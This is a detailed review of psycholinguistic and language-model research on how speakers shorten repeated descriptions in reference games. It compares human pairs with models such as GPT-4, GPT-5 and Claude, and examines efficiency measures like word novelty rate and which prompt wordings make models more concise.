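# Efficient communication in language models: default behaviour, explicit instructions and latent capability

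## How people shorten repeated descriptions, and how this is measured

Communicative efficiency means getting a message across with less combined effort from speaker and listener, at equal or better accuracy. People become more efficient when they refer to the same thing repeatedly, shortening a sentence-long description to a word or two that both partners understand. Language models mostly keep giving long descriptions when nobody asks them to be brief, but several shorten them when a prompt tells them exactly how. It is hard to tell whether those models already had the ability or are only following the instructions without knowing what people do in the same task and what counts as becoming more efficient.

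### The repeated reference game

Psychologists use the repeated reference game to study how people shorten repeated descriptions. A speaker describes targets from a fixed set so that a listener can pick them out, and each target recurs over several rounds. Some studies call the two players the director and the matcher. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer described the shortening in 1964.

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tests models with a version of the game in which both players see the same four photographs. The photographs look alike, and each player sees them in a different order, so the speaker can't identify one by its position. Only the speaker knows which photograph is the target. The speaker types a description, and the listener picks a photograph. The speaker then learns which photograph the listener picked, and the listener learns which one was right. Each photograph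 is the target once per round, and the order changes from round to round. A game has six rounds, or 24 trials, so the speaker describes each photograph six times.

In one of the human games in this collection, the speaker first described a photograph of a truck by a bridge as "dirty truck going towards the bridge". In the second round the speaker shortened this to "dirty truck going to bridge". In the third, the speaker complained about how easy the game was, then repeated the phrase. From the fourth round to the end, the message was "dirty truck".

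Abstract figures start with longer descriptions because they have no ready-made names. *From Partners to Populations*, by Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, gives the classic example of "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" becoming "martini". Pairs can shorten a description to one or two words in three to six repetitions, and people who missed the early rounds often cannot understand the short version. When the players can talk freely, they also take fewer turns. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes one pair who needed 54 words and six turns to agree on which figure was meant the first time, 11 words and two turns the third time, and four words and two turns the sixth.

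Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) give the most detailed record in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*. They analysed 83 pairs who typed to each other about twelve tangrams (silhouettes built from simple geometric pieces) over six rounds, 72 trials in all. Messages got much shorter on average, and words that disappeared together tended to come from the same phrase or clause. Speakers dropped over 90% of their pronouns, conjunctions and determiners between the first round and the last, but only 59% of their nouns. Distinctive words were also more likely to survive. In a first description, the word that the speaker had used for the fewest other figures survived to the last round 24% to 31% of the time, depending on how one breaks ties, compared with 3% to 7% for a word picked at random.

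People shorten descriptions mainly by dropping words, but they also bring in new ones. In the tangram games, 57% of the words in final descriptions had already appeared in the first description of the same figure. The rest came in later; one pair first called a figure "portrait" in the third round. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, found a similar mix when they sorted the changes that human speakers made from round to round in a word-based version of the game. In 66% of cases the speaker only dropped a phrase, in 19% the speaker reworded, and in 15% the speaker switched to a different feature of the target.

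### Why descriptions shrink and then stay the same

A speaker could identify the referent by repeating the first description every time, so the shortening needs an explanation. The philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) provided part of one in *Logic and Conversation*, where he proposed that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate and follow certain maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. What the exchange requires depends on what the listener already knows. After one successful round, the listener knows more, so the original description gives more information than the exchange requires.

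The maxim covers how much a speaker conveys but not which words they choose. Someone who called the same object a "dirty truck", then a "grey lorry", then a "muddy vehicle" would satisfy it in every round. People rarely vary their wording like this, and the reason has to do with the listener.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that speakers and listeners establish reference together in conversation. Most accounts before the 1980s had treated the speaker as a kind of writer, who issues a description and leaves the reader to decode it. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account, the speaker presents a noun phrase, and the listener either accepts it or asks for repair. Acceptance can be open ("okay", a nod), or the listener can simply let the conversation move on. The reference enters their common ground, the information that each knows the other shares,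 only once both take it as understood. Throughout, they try to minimise their joint effort, a principle usually called least collaborative effort. A cryptic two-word description takes the speaker little effort, but it increases the pair's total effort if the listener has to ask three questions. Longer descriptions or negotiation therefore save effort early on, but not later. In the tangram games of Hawkins and colleagues, 75% of listeners sent at least one message during the first round, and only 4% did in the last. About half of all listener messages contained a question mark.

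On this account, changing the wording also makes more work for the listener, who must figure out whether the new words refer to the same thing. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark developed this idea in 1996 as "conceptual pacts", which *When conceptual pacts are broken* (Metzing and Brennan, 2003) describes as temporary, flexible agreements to view an object in a particular way. Brennan and Clark found that people in two separate conversations chose the same term for the same common object only about 10% of the time, although partners within a conversation mostly kept to one term. They also tested pacts against Grice's principle that speakers give no more information than needed. As the University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground* page explains, their card game tested whether speakers drop an over-informative expression once a simpler one would do, or keep it because the pair has been using it.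 Shared history had a strong effect, and speakers kept using the old labels with the same partner after the set of objects had changed.

Most research on language models uses "convention" to mean a short, stable expression that two partners have come to share for one referent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, instead use "convention" for word meanings that a whole language community knows, and "conceptual pact" for what two partners work out between themselves.

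Two findings link the shortening to the partner rather than to practice alone. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds, and speakers went back to long descriptions before shortening them again. In the tangram games, speakers shortened a description more after the listener had picked correctly than after a mistake. This difference appeared the next time the same figure was the target, but not on the very next trial, when the target was a different figure. A general dip in attention or mood after an error would have produced the opposite pattern.

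### Measuring length, accuracy and stability

A convention is short, it works, and it stays put, and researchers need a separate measure for each of these.

Message length is the simplest measure, but its unit varies by study. Hua and Artzi count tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and use one model's tokenizer for every speaker so that the counts are comparable. Hua and colleagues count characters. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) counts words and punctuation marks. Percentage changes can be compared across studies reasonably well, unlike absolute lengths.

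Listener accuracy is the share of trials on which the listener picks the target. With four candidates, guessing gives 25%. Length means little without accuracy, since a speaker who typed "thing" every time would be brief but wouldn't help the listener find the target. Vaduguru and colleagues also time how long a human listener takes to respond, which measures the listener's effort more directly than any other measure in this literature.

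For stability, Hua and Artzi introduced the word novelty rate (WNR). They take the message for a target in one round and the message for the same target in the round before, and reduce both to content words: nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, plus pronouns, numbers and prepositions. Then they count the edits that turn the earlier message into the later one, as in the word error rate familiar from speech recognition, except that deletions are free. With $S$ substitutions, $I$ insertions and $|m_{N-1}|$ content words in the earlier message,

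$$\text{WND}_N = S + I, \qquad \text{WNR}_N = \frac{S + I}{|m_{N-1}|}.$$

The unnormalised count is the word novelty distance (WND). It ignores deletions because people drop words as they settle on a convention. In the truck example, the second message swaps "towards" for "to" in a message of five content words, so WND is 1 and WNR is 0.2. The step to "dirty truck" involves only deletions, so both measures are zero. The third-round grumble, taken as typed, adds six or seven content words to a message that had five, so WNR rises above 1, although a rate perhaps should not. Hawkins and colleagues removed this sort of chatter from their tangram corpus by hand.

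WNR depends on exact words. Earlier work compared messages by the similarity of their word embeddings, numerical representations of meaning that are nearly identical for "the car" and "the automobile". Hua and Artzi wanted to count a switch between such synonyms as a change, because it breaks a convention even though the meaning stays the same. In their data the two measures still agreed, with WNR falling whenever embedding similarity rose from one round to the next.

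Zeng and colleagues measure stability from the other side, by what the speaker reuses. Write $A$ for the content words of the earlier expression and $B$ for those of the current one. Relative lexical overlap is the share of the current expression that comes from the earlier one, and the Jaccard index divides the same shared words by all the distinct words in either:

$$\text{RLO} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

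(For relative overlap, a word that occurs twice in both expressions counts twice.)

The difference in the denominator matters. Suppose a speaker first describes a photograph as "tall bearded man holding two striped surfboards outdoors", which is eight content words. In the next round, the speaker might type any of these four messages.

| Next message | Content words | WND | WNR | Relative overlap | Jaccard |
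|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two striped surfboards" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.375 |
| the same eight words again | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| the same eight words plus "barefoot" and "smiling" | 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "guy carrying boards" | 3 | 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows the human pattern. The speaker keeps three of eight words and adds none, so relative overlap is a perfect 1.0. Jaccard is only 3/8, or 0.375, because the five dropped words stay in the denominator. It therefore penalises the shortening that people show, and ranks the message that grew by two words above the one that shrank to a usable label. Zeng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.87 between the two measures in their corpus, so the choice may not matter much over a whole set of dialogues. It matters most for heavily shortened descriptions, which are the ones of interest.

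Relative overlap and WNR have their own limitation, which the first two rows show: neither distinguishes a speaker who shortens a description from one who repeats the same sentence in every round. Length therefore has to be reported alongside them. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, human pairs had to match twelve baskets over four rounds. Their accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% and their dialogues shrank by about 75 words a round, but relative overlap stayed above one half and showed no trend.

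WNR can also fall simply because messages are getting longer. Suppose the speaker with the surfboards keeps every old word and adds two new ones each round, so that the message grows from 8 content words to 10, 12 and 14. WND is 2 each time, but WNR falls from 0.25 to 0.20 to 0.17 because the two additions are divided by the length of the previous message, which keeps growing. Relative overlap improves from 0.80 to 0.83 to 0.86. By either measure the speaker seems to be settling on a description, even though the listener has more to read every round. Hua and Artzi observed this in one of the models they tested, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision.

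Shrinking messages distort WNR in the opposite direction. In the bottom row of the table, every word is new, yet WNR is only 0.375 because the divisor is the length of the previous message, which had eight words. If the speaker next replaced those three words with three new ones, WND would stay at 3 but WNR would rise to 1.0. WND can also mislead when messages are short, since a speaker who uses a different single word every round has a WND of only 1 but no convention. To judge whether a pair has formed a convention, readers should look at length, accuracy and WND together, and turn to WNR when the messages are very short.

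WNR and WND also depend on word order. Changing "red kite, beach" to "beach, kite" counts as one edit even though the speaker has added no new words, whereas relative overlap stays at 1.0.

### The human baseline, and the people who do not converge

Researchers usually compare models with people who "spontaneously" become more efficient, and the word is accurate in the sense that people aren't told to do so. When Hua and colleagues recruited 200 people online to act as speakers, their instructions didn't mention adaptation or efficiency. Speakers had to describe everyday words such as "dustpan" and "laundry basket" without using the words themselves. They earned $2.60 a game, plus three cents each time the listener picked correctly. The listener was a GPT-4o model, though the speakers did not know this. They received no bonus for brevity, but they had to type every word, and shorter messages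 let them finish sooner for the same fee, so they had an unstated incentive to be brief.

By the sixth round, speakers in the published baseline averaged 17.3 characters a message and a WND of 0.38. This baseline excludes 35.5% of speakers, who kept writing long messages with new words in them. To identify this group, Hua and colleagues averaged each speaker's WND over rounds four to six, by which time conventions should have formed, and fitted a statistical model that divides such scores into clusters. They excluded the cluster with the highest novelty. Its speakers started with about the same accuracy as the others but ended with lower accuracy. In a pilot of 49 games where the listener was also human, the same cut-off put 30.6% of speakers in this group, so the artificial listener probably did not cause the behaviour.

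Vaduguru and colleagues found the same thing with pictures and human listeners. By a similar clustering, 9 of 30 speakers failed to converge when describing photographs and 6 of 12 when describing tangrams, for a total of 15 of 42, or 36%. The samples are small, and the model sorted the 30 photograph speakers into seven clusters, so its classifications of borderline cases are doubtful. Still, the gap between the groups is wide. Late in the game, the photograph speakers classed as consistent fell into clusters averaging 0.1 and 1.2 new words per message, while the other clusters averaged from 2.7 to nearly 10. Listeners also took longer to respond to the inconsistent speakers.

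Hua and colleagues attribute the non-convergence to some participants misreading the instructions and concluding that they should change their wording every time. This is plausible in a game that gives such light instructions and bans the target word. It fits less well with a picture game that has no forbidden words, and Vaduguru and colleagues, who include Hua and Artzi, do not settle on an explanation.

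The basic finding still holds. Hawkins and colleagues filtered their 83 tangram pairs for completed games, native English and a minimum level of accuracy, but not for convergence, and the average description still shrank strongly. However, the finding does not apply to everyone. In these recent online games, only roughly two thirds of people shortened and stabilised their descriptions without being told to.

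When comparing models with people, how the human speakers were selected matters more than the percentage. The researchers chose the speakers behind the human WND of 0.38 for their low WND, so the figure describes speakers who converge, not the average participant. It is a fair target for training but too strict a standard for what humans do by default, since about a third of the human speakers would also have failed it. If that third did misread the task, they could presumably have converged under a clearer instruction. In that case, a human's or model's failure to shorten descriptions unprompted is weak evidence of an inability to do so.

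## Default behaviour: what models do when not asked to be brief

Default behaviour is what a model does when given a task without instructions about the behaviour researchers are measuring. In a repeated reference game, a default prompt would explain the roles, the targets and the reply format, but include no instructions about length or reusing earlier wording.

Few prompts in this literature fully meet that definition. In the basic speaker prompt for their photograph game, Hua and Artzi ask for messages shorter than 20 words, and Hua and colleagues allow up to 15 in their word-based game. Such caps keep the first description short, so the model has less to cut later. Hua and Artzi also tell the speaker that it may adjust its messages to the listener's accuracy, and Hua and colleagues tell it that the same items will come up again. The model pairs in Zeng and colleagues' basket game never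 shortened their descriptions, but this was not strictly default behaviour because they had been told to be concise but informative.

A prompt without any such hints would still not be neutral, because training has already given the model a usual reply length and developers offer settings that change it. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tried 12 combinations of GPT-5's settings for reasoning effort and verbosity before their main experiment. They chose high reasoning effort and medium verbosity because that combination was the most accurate and never gave away the target's label, so in effect they chose a message length for reasons unrelated to length. Even with the same instructions, people and models are in different positions, because people have to type every word. A finding about default behaviour is therefore specific to the prompt and settings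 tested, and it is stronger when it holds across several.

### GPT-5 under the human players' instructions

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested GPT-5 under conditions close to a strict default. Their prompt gave the model the same instructions the human players saw, plus notes on how to format a reply. They ran the model at low reasoning effort.

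Jones and colleagues compared pairs of people, pairs of two GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs in which nobody told the person what kind of partner they had. They kept data from 109 people. Each pair saw a grid of ten tangrams and played 50 turns, split into five rounds in which each figure was the target once. The players swapped the roles of speaker and listener every turn, and after each turn both learned the target and the listener's choice.

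| Pair | Words per description, first to last round | Listener accuracy | Lexical overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20 to 6 | 81% to 93% | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 58 to 56 | 56% to 99% | highest in every round, about twice the human figure by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | about 30 by the end | 54% to 70% | 0.23 to 0.30 |

Human pairs cut their descriptions by 70%, and GPT-5 pairs cut theirs by 3%. Accounts of the 3% fall differ. Jones and colleagues report that length fell by a statistically significant amount for every kind of pair, and their abstract lists decreasing length among the signs that models form conventions, but they later write that the GPT-5 pairs' message length "barely dropped". Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Jones, summarise the same result in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential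 Communication* by saying that message length "did not decrease".

All of these phrases describe the same two-word change. A significance test checks whether a change is too consistent to attribute to chance, not whether it is large enough to matter. With 50 descriptions per game, even a very small change can be significant. At half a word per round, the GPT-5 pairs would have needed about 100 more rounds to get down to the six words that people reached in five rounds.

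The GPT-5 pairs became more efficient by one measure, the number of words per correct pick (description length divided by accuracy). This fell from about 104 to 57 for GPT-5 pairs and from about 25 to 6.5 for human pairs. Nearly all of the models' gain came from the listener making fewer mistakes.

The gain in accuracy also rules out a lack of memory as the reason the descriptions stayed long. GPT-5 listeners picked the wrong figure almost half the time in the first round, so the first descriptions were not clear enough on their own. Accuracy rose to 86% in the second round and 99% by the fourth. The pairs evidently used what had happened earlier in the game, which Jones and colleagues take as a sign that they built real conventions from context. The high overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Jaccard index favours repetition over shortening.

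Human and GPT-5 pairs also described the figures differently. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sort the descriptions. It classed 68% of those from human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater", but only 5% of those from GPT-5 pairs. The GPT-5 pairs mostly listed shapes and positions, or mixed such lists with an analogy. This may make their descriptions harder to shorten, since an analogy can identify a figure on its own, while one triangle from a list could belong to several figures.

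In the mixed pairs, people often proposed short labels that GPT-5 did not adopt, and they wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than other people wrote to human partners.

### Other tangram games

Wang and colleagues found the same wordiness in GPT-5 with different settings and a harder board. They adapted an existing game in which two people talk about 20 coloured tangram pieces, and gave GPT-5 the human instructions, which set no limit on length. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, against 7 for people. Human players came to use labels such as "the batman", while GPT-5 wrote descriptions such as a lime-green "three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". By the last fifth of a session, human pairs were using about 30% of the content words they had started with, while GPT-5 pairs stayed near 90%.

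This comparison is less closely matched than the one by Jones and colleagues. The human players spoke aloud. GPT-5's sessions ended as soon as a speaker gave away a piece's label, so GPT-5 pairs mentioned each piece only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people, and had fewer chances to shorten later mentions. Wang and colleagues reply that people already shorten at the second mention, when GPT-5 shortens little.

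GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds overall, but they failed more often later in the session, whereas accuracy rose over the ten-tangram game. Longer histories may have caused the later failures, but the two games differ in too many respects to be sure.

Some earlier models played too poorly for their results to reveal much about efficiency, since a pair that keeps failing has no reason to shorten its descriptions. Zhao and Conwell (2025), in *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, tested pairs of vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. *TRACE* (2026) lists the five models as GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their accuracy stayed between 10% and 30% over six rounds, while human pairs rose from 78% to 96%. The models had the full conversation and regular accuracy reports, and the speakers'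 first descriptions seemed largely accurate, which suggests that the listeners were the main problem.

### Two tests without pictures

Poor vision could explain some of this, since a speaker that is unsure what it or its partner sees might keep adding detail. Hua and colleagues eliminated this possible cause by using two text-only tests, which they ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

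Their first test was the word-based game described earlier. They built 47 sets of four related household items, such as "cleaning bucket", "kitchen broom", "laundry basket" and "dustpan", so that a vague description would fit more than one. Each model described every item six times to a GPT-4o-mini listener. No model became more efficient without further training. Many messages got longer as the game went on, and the models kept using new words for items they had already described, as the strongest models had done with photographs in 2024.

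The second test is closer to ordinary use. It uses conversations in which a human agent answers questions from official documents on subjects such as social security and motor vehicles. In one, a user asks how big an "official registered dealer sign" has to be, and a concise reply would call it "your sign". Hua and colleagues found 481 places where the agent had referred back to something with a phrase at least two words shorter than the original. They gave each model the conversation up to that point, the document and the relevant passage, and had it complete the agent's reply. GPT-4o then judged whether the model or the human had referred back more concisely.

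They summarise the results as a competence rate, the share of decided cases in which the model was at least as concise as the human. If the model was more concise in $M$ cases, the human was more concise in $H$, and the two tied in $T$, the rate is

$$\frac{M + T}{M + T + H}.$$

| Model, without further training | Model more concise | Tie | Human more concise | Competence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
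| GPT-4o | 73 | 203 | 192 | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 220 | 168 | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 227 | 160 | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88 | 244 | 130 | 71.9% |

The rates look respectable mainly because ties count in the model's favour. When ties are left out, GPT-4o was the more concise party in 28% of cases and Gemma in 40%. The two proprietary models did worse than the two small ones despite being much stronger at most tasks, so general ability does not seem to make a model more concise. GPT-4o, which was also the judge, ranked itself last, so favouritism is not much of a concern. Its judgements also agreed fairly well with the researchers' labels on 200 cases (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

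However, Hua and colleagues chose only cases where a person had shortened the phrase, which favours the human side because the models were compared with people at their most concise. A second human agent would probably have lost some of these comparisons too, and without a human score we cannot tell how far 59% is from ordinary human performance. The test also measures only conciseness, not whether the user would have understood the shorter phrase.

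### Pairs of models that were told to be quick

In one study, models shortened their messages somewhat by default. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, used PhotoBook, a game in which each player has to work out through conversation which of three pictures the partner also has. Pictures recur from round to round. Two copies of the same model played each game, and each model played 50 games. Games ended after three rounds because human players already settle on their wording by the second.

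| Players | Score (out of 18) | Words per game | Turns per game | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 | 52 |

The last column, words per turn, shows that people built up descriptions in many short exchanges, while the models gave long descriptions and waited for a reply.

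All three models used fewer words in the third round than in the first, although GPT-4o-mini and Claude used more in the second. This conflicts less with the other studies than it might seem to, because the prompt, taken from the human version of the game, included an instruction to identify the pictures "as quickly as possible", which amounts to a request for efficiency. Shorter rounds did not always come with better play. Scores rose over the game for GPT-4o-mini and people but fell for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

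Imai and colleagues also measured word novelty rate, which fell for every model but most steeply for people. They calculated it on descriptions that an automatic filter extracted from the conversation. In a manual check, almost everything the filter kept was a real description, but it missed 45% of the real descriptions, so the trend is based on about half of the descriptions the models wrote.

GPT-4.1's score of 15.0 overstates how well the pairs understood each other, because some of its apparent success came from imitation. Players in this game can see a partner's guesses if the partner reveals them, and GPT-4.1 tended to copy them. It gained more than a point when both players happened to have the same correct answers, compared with less than a tenth of a point for people.

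### Understanding someone else's short descriptions

Models do better when they only have to follow a speaker whose messages get shorter. In their 2024 listener experiments, Hua and Artzi gave models the speaker's messages from 54 recorded human games, in order, and told them the right answer after each pick. When the prompt showed the four photographs once, at the start, every model improved as the game went on. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus eventually reached 100%, compared with 99.5% for human listeners.

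GPT-4 needed the history of the game to maintain its accuracy. When Hua and Artzi removed it, accuracy fell from 87.5% in the first round to 83.8% in the last, as the human messages shrank to labels that mean little to someone who hasn't seen the earlier rounds. Claude scored below 60% throughout.

The perfect scores may have a simpler explanation than understanding, though. If the photographs are shown only once, each keeps the same letter for the whole game, so a listener could learn that "dirty truck" goes with Image B without looking at any picture. Hua and Artzi tested this by replacing the photographs with black squares. The models' accuracy started at or below the 25% expected from guessing and then improved, so they can learn to match messages to letters without seeing the photographs.

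Hua and Artzi tested whether models acting as listeners relied on the pictures or on the letters labelling them. They ran a game with real photographs for five rounds, then shuffled the photographs' letters in the sixth but kept scoring by the old ones. A listener that relied only on the letters would have stayed near 100%, while one that always followed the pictures would have dropped to around 25%, because a random shuffle leaves an average of one picture in four with its old letter. GPT-4 fell from 99.5% to 27.3% and Claude from 98.6% to 22.2%, so both followed the pictures when pictures and letters disagreed. IDEFICS, an open-source model, fell only to 69.4% and evidently relied more on the letters.

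This does not show how much the letters helped in the original game, where the two never disagreed. When the photographs appeared in a new order on every turn, as they did for human players, GPT-4 scored 88.9% in the first round and 91.2% in the last, an improvement that was not statistically significant. The prompt contained 96 images by the end, but their number did not cause the lower scores, because GPT-4 did about as well when the same images were repeated in a fixed order as when they were shown only once. About 91% is therefore a fairer figure for GPT-4's comprehension than 100%.

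Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, found a similar dependence on history in four open-weight models. They gave the models transcripts from ten human games with 12 tangrams and varied which earlier turns each model could see. With no earlier turns, the models' accuracy was only slightly better than chance (8.3%). With earlier turns from the same game, they reached about 80%. With turns from other groups' games, they reached only 30% to 50%, so the models were learning a particular group's labels as well as how the game works.

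People who read the same transcripts did well from the first round and stayed at about that level. The models caught up quickly, but they had an advantage because their transcripts included the correct answer to every earlier turn, whereas people learned only whether their own pick was right. The models could have been matching messages to letters here too, since the 12 figures kept their letters throughout. When Tan and colleagues removed the earlier turns about the figure being tested and left the rest of the game in place, accuracy was low again. Letter-matching would explain that drop, but so would never having heard the group's name for the figure.

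Even after allowing for shortcuts, the models could therefore use a shared history to work out what a short label meant, but they did not use it to produce short labels when they were the speakers.

### The newest models tested

Most of these models are now old. The newest one with published results as a speaker appears to be GPT-5.5, which Zeng, Paige and colleagues tested in June 2026. Both of their prompts mention brevity, and GPT-5.5 remained wordy under the milder one, which asks for concise but informative messages. The newest speaker tested with a prompt that doesn't mention brevity is GPT-5, from August 2025. The finding about default behaviour has held across several model families since 2024, but it may not describe the models people use now.

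Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested eight newer models as listeners, using human speakers' first-round descriptions of dogs, baskets and tangrams. GPT-5.5 scored 25 percentage points below people overall and 40 points below them on tangrams. Gemini 3.1 Pro came much closer, at 7 points below overall and 6 on tangrams. The human standard is demanding because Wang and Rambow kept only games in which people had done well and had not got worse over time. Even so, GPT-5.5's difficulty with human descriptions suggests that GPT-5 pairs reached 99% accuracy partly because the speaker was another copy of GPT-5. Mixed pairs in the same experiment reached only 70%.

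## From a general principle to an exact procedure: which instructions work

GPT-4 could follow human speakers as their descriptions got shorter, but it did not shorten its own descriptions when it was the speaker. In 2024, Hua and Artzi tested how explicit the instructions had to be before GPT-4 and four other models would shorten theirs. They tried four increasingly explicit prompts on every model. Those models are now obsolete, but later studies have used similar prompts, and the experiment still gives some of the clearest evidence about which parts of an instruction matter.

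### Four prompts for the photograph game

The speakers were GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, Claude 3 Opus and two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4 was always the listener. The games used the photographs from the same 54 human games as Hua and Artzi's listener experiments, and the speakers saw the photographs once, at the start. Hua and Artzi turned off random sampling, so changes in a model's wording between rounds were not due to chance.

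| Prompt | What it adds | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, task only | nothing about efficiency | longer over the game | longer over the game | longer over the game |
| S2, Gricean | give enough information and no more | shorter, but far less so than people; many new words | no reported shortening | shorter; many new words |
| S3, shorten | make messages shorter every trial | shorter; many new words | shorter; many new words | shorter; many new words |
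| S4, shorten and reuse | take words from earlier messages, then stop changing them | shorter and stable | shorter and stable | shorter and stable |

The Gricean prompt takes its name from the maxim of quantity. The maxim alone brought no substantial improvement, so Hua and Artzi added a hint. They told the speaker to consider how the amount of information needed might change as the game went on and how well the listener had been doing. With the hint, Claude and GPT-4 began to shorten their messages, but both kept introducing new words, and their word novelty rate (WNR) stayed well above the human level.

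In the shortening prompt, Hua and Artzi told the speaker to condense its messages more and more as the listener came to understand it. They consider this narrower than the Gricean instruction because people in other kinds of task can adapt to a partner without using fewer words. The prompt did make messages shorter over time. With GPT-4 and Gemini, message length fell in a pattern similar to people's, although their messages were longer than people's in every round. Claude's messages started much longer than the other models' but ended as short as people's.

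GPT-4 still kept changing its wording. In the game with the truck by the bridge, the human speaker ended with "dirty truck", while GPT-4's last three messages were "bridge construction", "overpass work" and "concrete mixer". These are as short as the human label, but neither of the last two shares a word with the message before it, so GPT-4's WNR was 1.0 in both rounds, while the human speaker's was 0.

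The final prompt added two rules about wording. When shortening a message, the speaker had to use only words from its earlier messages for the same photograph. Once a message could not get any shorter, the speaker had to keep using it. With these rules, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude all shortened their messages and settled on stable wording.

The new rules cover almost exactly what WNR measures, so a model that follows them will score close to zero. Hua and Artzi developed the prompts in response to what the models were failing to do, and by the end they had written the main features of human behaviour into the instruction. The model still had to choose which words to keep so that the listener could tell four similar photographs apart.

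IDEFICS and LLaVA did not respond to any of this. They kept repeating their first message for each photograph, even though Hua and Artzi had tuned the prompt wording separately for each model on a set of easier pilot games. To find out why, Hua and Artzi made a second version of each of the 54 human transcripts, in which the speaker repeats the first-round messages in every later round. Both models gave the repetitive version a higher probability than the real one in all 54 cases.

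Hua and Artzi conclude that the two models strongly prefer repetition. That may be right, but almost any language model can easily predict repeated text, even one that would shorten its messages if asked. Results from GPT-4, Gemini or Claude would make the test more convincing, but Hua and Artzi could not get them because the companies' interfaces did not allow it.

Hua and Artzi's conference poster places the prompts on a line from "generalizable" to "task-specific" and marks both explicit prompts as less generalizable. Their paper goes further, arguing that prompt engineering is unlikely to be the solution because rules written for this game would not carry over to other conversations. This is plausible, but they did not test the explicit prompts on any other task.

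### GPT-5.2 with a rule about conciseness

In their first basket study, from January 2026, Zeng and colleagues gave a much newer model a general principle. The speaker describes twelve baskets one at a time, and the listener looks for each in a pool of 18 while the two chat freely. (One passage in the paper gives the pool size as 16, but the prompts and the picture of the full set both have 18.) The speaker's instructions included the rule "Be concise but informative; favor short turns over longer ones," but no hint that less information might be enough in later rounds.

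Eighteen pairs of GPT-5.2 models played four rounds, with the model's reasoning setting at "none" so that it would reply quickly.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per round | 1,355 | 1,403 | 1,422 | 1,384 |
| Baskets placed correctly | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |

In the last round, the pairs still used about 115 words per basket, although they had already discussed each basket three times. Some of these words came from the listener. Human listeners mostly typed "done" or "got it" after placing a basket, whereas GPT-5.2 tended to repeat the speaker's whole description. In some sessions, every turn ended with a confirmation question.

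The falling accuracy is harder to interpret than the wordiness. The speaker sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. The prompt also included a misleading sentence next to each round's picture, which described feedback from previous rounds as showing "DIFFERENT baskets", although every round used the same twelve targets in a new order. A speaker relying on this sentence would have had little reason to reuse an old label. The models also had the transcripts of earlier rounds but not the pictures, so they had no easy way to check which basket a label had referred to.

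Zeng and colleagues tested whether the pattern would hold under several variations, running each only once or twice. In one, they removed the communication rules and the instruction to reason before replying. The models then used 1,055 words in the first round and 1,173 in the last, somewhat fewer than with the rules. With so few sessions the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the conciseness rule was keeping messages short. Pairing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 did not help either, and one pairing with Claude used almost 2,700 words in its first round.

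More reasoning had a less clear effect. At the highest setting, the total number of words fell only from 1,981 to 1,809. But the number of words describing the baskets fell by about half, from 663 to 327, and the pair placed every basket correctly in the last round. Zeng and colleagues count this condition as showing no common ground, because accuracy did not improve steadily from round to round. One or two sessions are too few to support a firm conclusion either way, so more time to reason may still help a model apply a general principle. Their later comparison of prompts did not vary reasoning effort.

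### The same task under two prompts

The January result seemed to conflict with another from early 2026. In a follow-up to their tangram experiment, Jones and colleagues had explicitly told pairs of GPT-5 copies to keep their descriptions very short and to shorten them over the game. The pairs did so and remained accurate. The two studies used different objects, models and prompts, any of which could have caused the disagreement.

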